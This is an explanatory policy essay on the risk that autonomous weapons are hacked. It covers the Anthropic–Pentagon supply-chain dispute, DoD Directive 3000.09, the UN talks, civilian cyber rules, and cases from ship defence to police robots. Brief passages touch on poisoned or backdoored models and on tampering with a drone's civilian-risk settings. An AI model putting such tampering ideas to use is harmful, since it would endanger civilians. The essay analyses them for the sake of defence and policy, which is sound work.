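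An opponent's lack of scruples affects the comparison. If enemy weapons react faster than British ones, a faster British weapon may save more lives and so justify a higher risk of hacking. But Russia having a similar weapon does not make the British one harder to hack, and an opponent who accepts no limits will also try to hijack any weapon Britain deploys.

The cybersecurity strategist Matthew Rosenquist takes a middle position in Help Net Security. He expects responsible governments to use autonomous weapons and does not want to stop them, but he wants enforceable agreements, a ban on targeting non-combatants, and an authority that can investigate after an attack. He thinks the gravest danger is that governments will deliberately use these weapons on civilians, and defences against hackers would not prevent that.

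### Two disputes about reliability

David Omand ran GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, in 1996 and 1997. In 2014 he chaired a University of Birmingham commission which doubted that autonomous weapons could safely distinguish civilians from fighters, or judge whether an attack was proportionate. He has since changed his mind, according to Vesti.bg's account of his 2026 interview with *The Guardian*. Omand now thinks that generative AI could let a drone apply the moral rules soldiers already use. Before a mission, a person would decide how much weight the drone gives each of six variables, including the expected share of civilians near the target. The person would then supervise the drone without approving each shot (a role known as "on the loop"). Omand thinks this could be ethically better than leaving split-second decisions to people.

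Chris Cole, director of the campaign group Drone Wars UK, called Omand's position ridiculous and dangerous, arguing that AI only processes data and cannot make judgements.

Omand and Cole disagree about reliability, meaning whether the machine would decide well when nobody is interfering with it. Omand could be right about that and his drone could still be insecure. His proposal also gives intruders a new target, the setting for civilian risk, which they could change without touching the sensors or the flight software. The drone would then make its moral calculation correctly but with the wrong numbers, and from outside the result would look like its commanders' decision. An army could make this harder by signing and logging the settings. Omand presumably knows about the problem, since he advises an investment firm that backs cybersecurity companies, but it is not among his reported reasons.

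The AI company Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon also started with reliability. While renegotiating a contract, Anthropic asked the Pentagon not to use its models in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose and said that existing laws and policies made the restrictions unnecessary, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the best current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but left open that later ones might be.

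The Pentagon responded by labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation it normally keeps for companies linked to opponents such as China. The courts have been divided:

- On March 26 a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic, but on April 8 an appeals court in Washington refused to block the designation while it considered the case, as Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reported.
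- At a hearing in May, one of the three appeals judges called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice by the company. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* indicates in its headline that the court as a whole leaned the other way.
- By late October Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*.

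"Supply-chain risk" is a security term for suppliers who might sabotage or subvert a system. Nobody has publicly accused Anthropic of planting a backdoor, but a supplier that can withdraw or alter a model has some of a keyholder's power, and an army has good reason to dislike that. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum barred AI companies from withdrawing a deployed model from military use on their own, even over safety concerns, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*.

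The restriction protects the military from a supplier that changes its mind, but it does not stop an outsider from tampering with the model. It may even make tampering harder to remedy, because a company that discovered after delivery that someone had poisoned its model would presumably have to persuade the Pentagon to stop using it.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The most detailed public rules on the hacking of autonomous weapons are probably those in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) directed designers to consider the consequences of "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), refers instead to "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". The old wording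 covered takeovers, and the new wording seems to add lesser interference, such as feeding false signals to a sensor or locking out a supervisor.

Under the directive, designers must match a weapon's cybersecurity and protection against tampering to the harm that interference could cause. Its definition of failure includes cyberattacks, infiltration of suppliers, spoofing, jamming and decoys. Weapons must go through repeated cyber tests, and those with AI must be resilient to adversarial attacks. After a weapon enters service, the armed forces must watch for changes that require new tests. The 2023 version also calls for technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain, a provision that Scharre (2023) attributes to the rise of deep learning since the first version.

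Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before they enter service. The deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need.

The directive does not specify how secure a weapon must be. It calls for reducing the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and states that this does not mean the lowest possible risk. Some trade-off is unavoidable, because eliminating the risk would require a weapon that never fires. But the Pentagon decides what level of risk is acceptable and does not have to publish it. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the risks of these weapons, including security risks.

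Some requirements conflict in practice. Before a weapon enters service, tests must show that its owners can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. That is sensible for a drone that soon returns to base, but a vessel waiting at sea without a radio could comply only by adding one, which would make it less secure.

The directive also classes many homing missiles as semi-autonomous, so they do not need the senior review. A missile may qualify if its users' tactics make it very likely that, when its sensor switches on, the only targets in view are ones an operator chose. An enemy who spoofed the missile's position could put something else in view. The missile would then select a target that no operator had chosen, but the directive would still class it as semi-autonomous.

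It is unclear how closely the Pentagon follows its own guidance. In October 2026 the GAO published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects, including weapons. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and officials on four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Those principles come from a 2021 memo separate from the directive, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But monitoring is one of the few ways to notice an intruder. The office that promotes the principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts as of February.

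As of March 2026, the directive had last been revised in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On June 5, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by September 3, but no new version appears to have become public by early December.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that the definition of an autonomous weapon cover the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as well as the drone that delivers the explosive. This broader definition would make sense for security, because an intruder in the targeting software could misdirect weapons that have no autonomy of their own.

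### The UN talks

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. In 2019 they endorsed 11 guiding principles. Under principle (f), states developing or acquiring such weapons "should" consider physical security, safeguards "against hacking or data spoofing", and the risk of terrorists getting hold of them. The principle is not binding, and a state could comply by considering these risks without acting on them.

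In *Weaponssecurity, comply or explain*, van de Pol (2021) argues that cybersecurity has had too little attention in this debate, and that states need common definitions, transparency and standards with some way to ensure compliance. Otherwise they may rush weapons into service without proper security. Verification would be hard. Inspectors can count missiles, but to check a weapon's security they would need its code, which armies are very reluctant to show rivals.

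The talks made some progress in 2026, when a group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, according to a United Nations transcript. At a five-day review conference in Geneva in November, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Decisions require consensus, so any one of the three could have blocked it.

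The conference ended early on November 21 with a compromise that gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The ICRC also pointed to a call for negotiations that 163 states had backed in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. At the end of 2026, the only text from these talks that governments have endorsed and that deals specifically with hacking is a one-sentence request that they consider it.

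### Civilian rules that leave weapons out

Rules for civilian machines are stricter in one respect, because a maker that breaks them can lose the right to sell. UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to assess and manage the risk of cyberattacks throughout a vehicle's life. The EU has applied it to all new cars since July 2024, and Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan there because its older design did not comply. The United States does not use this system of approvals, and EU law makes approval optional for vehicles built for the armed forces or the police.

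The EU's Machinery Regulation, which HeadTopics says will apply from January 20, 2027, includes a rule on malicious interference that covers robots. But the regulation excludes weapons and machines specially designed for military or police purposes.

An army may still benefit from these rules if it buys civilian robots. A robot dog sold to European factories will have to resist interference, and an army that buys the same model should get the same protection. It loses some of that protection if it opens up the robot's internal network to attach a gun.

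US restrictions on foreign drones, by contrast, began with the military. In 2019 Congress barred the Pentagon from buying or operating Chinese drones, and in 2023 it extended the ban on purchases to other federal agencies. Both laws have exceptions, including for testing and for training against enemy drones. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones for the US market unless security officials clear them. Owners could keep flying models the commission had already approved.

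| Rule | What it says about hacking | Force | Armed military robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Design, test and monitor weapons against interference | Binding within the Pentagon | Covered |
| UN guiding principle (f) | Consider hacking, spoofing and theft | Not binding | Covered if they fall within the talks |
| UN Regulation 155 | Manage cyber risk throughout a vehicle's life | A condition of sale where it applies | Approval optional in the EU |
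| EU Machinery Regulation | Interference must not make a machine dangerous | A condition of sale from January 2027 | Excluded |
| US limits on foreign drones | Avoid suppliers who might tamper | Binding on federal buyers, with wider limits on new models | Drones covered, with exceptions |

Banning a country's products is a crude defence against tampering before delivery. It may keep out a deliberate backdoor, but it doesn't reveal unintentional flaws in domestic machines, such as those in the Vision 60, which comes from a company in Philadelphia.

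### A ship's missile defence

A missile that comes over the horizon 20 kilometres from a warship and flies at 300 metres per second hits it in 67 seconds. At three times that speed the crew has 22 seconds, and several missiles may come at once. A rule that a person must approve every shot could get the crew killed. The US directive exempts autonomous defences against such attacks from senior review if an operator supervises them and they shoot at objects rather than people, but its security requirements still apply.

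A hacker could make the gun shoot down a friendly aircraft, as the Patriot did by mistake, or keep it from firing when a missile arrives. The second outcome would be terrible, but a ship without an automatic gun faces every missile that way. The gun's short range and limited ammunition also limit the harm a hacker could do, and sailors can cut its power. The comparative premise therefore fails here. Most prohibition campaigners need not object, since they propose to restrict supervised guns that shoot at missiles, not to ban them.

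However, the American exemption also covers weapons that defend a base from elsewhere over a network, and weapons that protect uncrewed vessels. There may be nobody near these weapons to shut them off, and an attacker who blocks the network also stops the supervisor from intervening. These weapons should go through the senior review, even though the gun on a crewed ship does not need it.

### A border sentry gun

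A fixed gun on a border targets people, who move much more slowly than missiles. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second takes over three minutes to cross 300 metres, which gives an operator enough time to look at the video, call a patrol or shout a warning. South Korea has tried sentry guns on its border with the North, and their maker said they could not fire without a person's order.

An autonomous version of the gun would save the army only the wages of a few operators. It would stand in the same place for years, within reach of an enemy who would have plenty of time to study it, and it could shoot at people without anyone's approval. The risk of hacking is therefore a strong reason to refuse autonomy in this case. The US directive would require a senior review because the gun's targets are people, but it would not forbid the weapon. Stop Killer Robots would ban it for the same reason,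 even if it could not be hacked.

Whether hacking also rules out a remotely controlled gun depends on how the guns are connected and controlled. An enemy who bribes one human guard can cross one stretch of border for one night. If 50 guns share a console, an intruder who takes it over could open the whole border or fire along all of it. The army can avoid most of this risk because a gun fixed in place can have a buried cable, metal stops that limit where it points, and a separate firing switch at each post. With those precautions, the remote gun may be no easier to subvert than a guard, in which case the objection to it has to rest on something other than hacking.

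### A police robot

None of the rules in the table covers the security of an armed police robot in an American city. The Pentagon's directive applies only to the Pentagon, and Regulation 155 and the Machinery Regulation do not apply in the United States. Federal limits on foreign drones would not apply to a ground robot from an American maker. That leaves state laws, city policies and the police department's judgement.

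The risk of hacking is a weak objection to a one-off use like the one in Dallas. A hijacker would have had to prepare for an event that nobody expected, or break in within a few hours. If the detonator has its own circuit, someone who took over the driving controls could move the charge but not set it off. The usual alternative, officers with rifles, can also go wrong.

The benefit is also small, because police rarely need to kill with a robot and can often wait a suspect out. Since the risk and the benefit are both small, the decision should depend more on whether police would use force too readily when no officer is in danger, and on who would answer for a mistake.

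The risk of hacking is a stronger reason to refuse if a department keeps its robots or drones armed all year, connected to a supplier's servers and stationed near the public. An attacker then has months to look for a flaw, and one weak server might expose every city that bought the same model, as happened with robot lawnmowers and vacuum cleaners. Such a flaw would be serious in drones stationed in schools, even if they carry only irritants. A department that wants to keep the option of lethal force can avoid most of this risk by storing the explosive separately from the robot until a commander decides to use them together.
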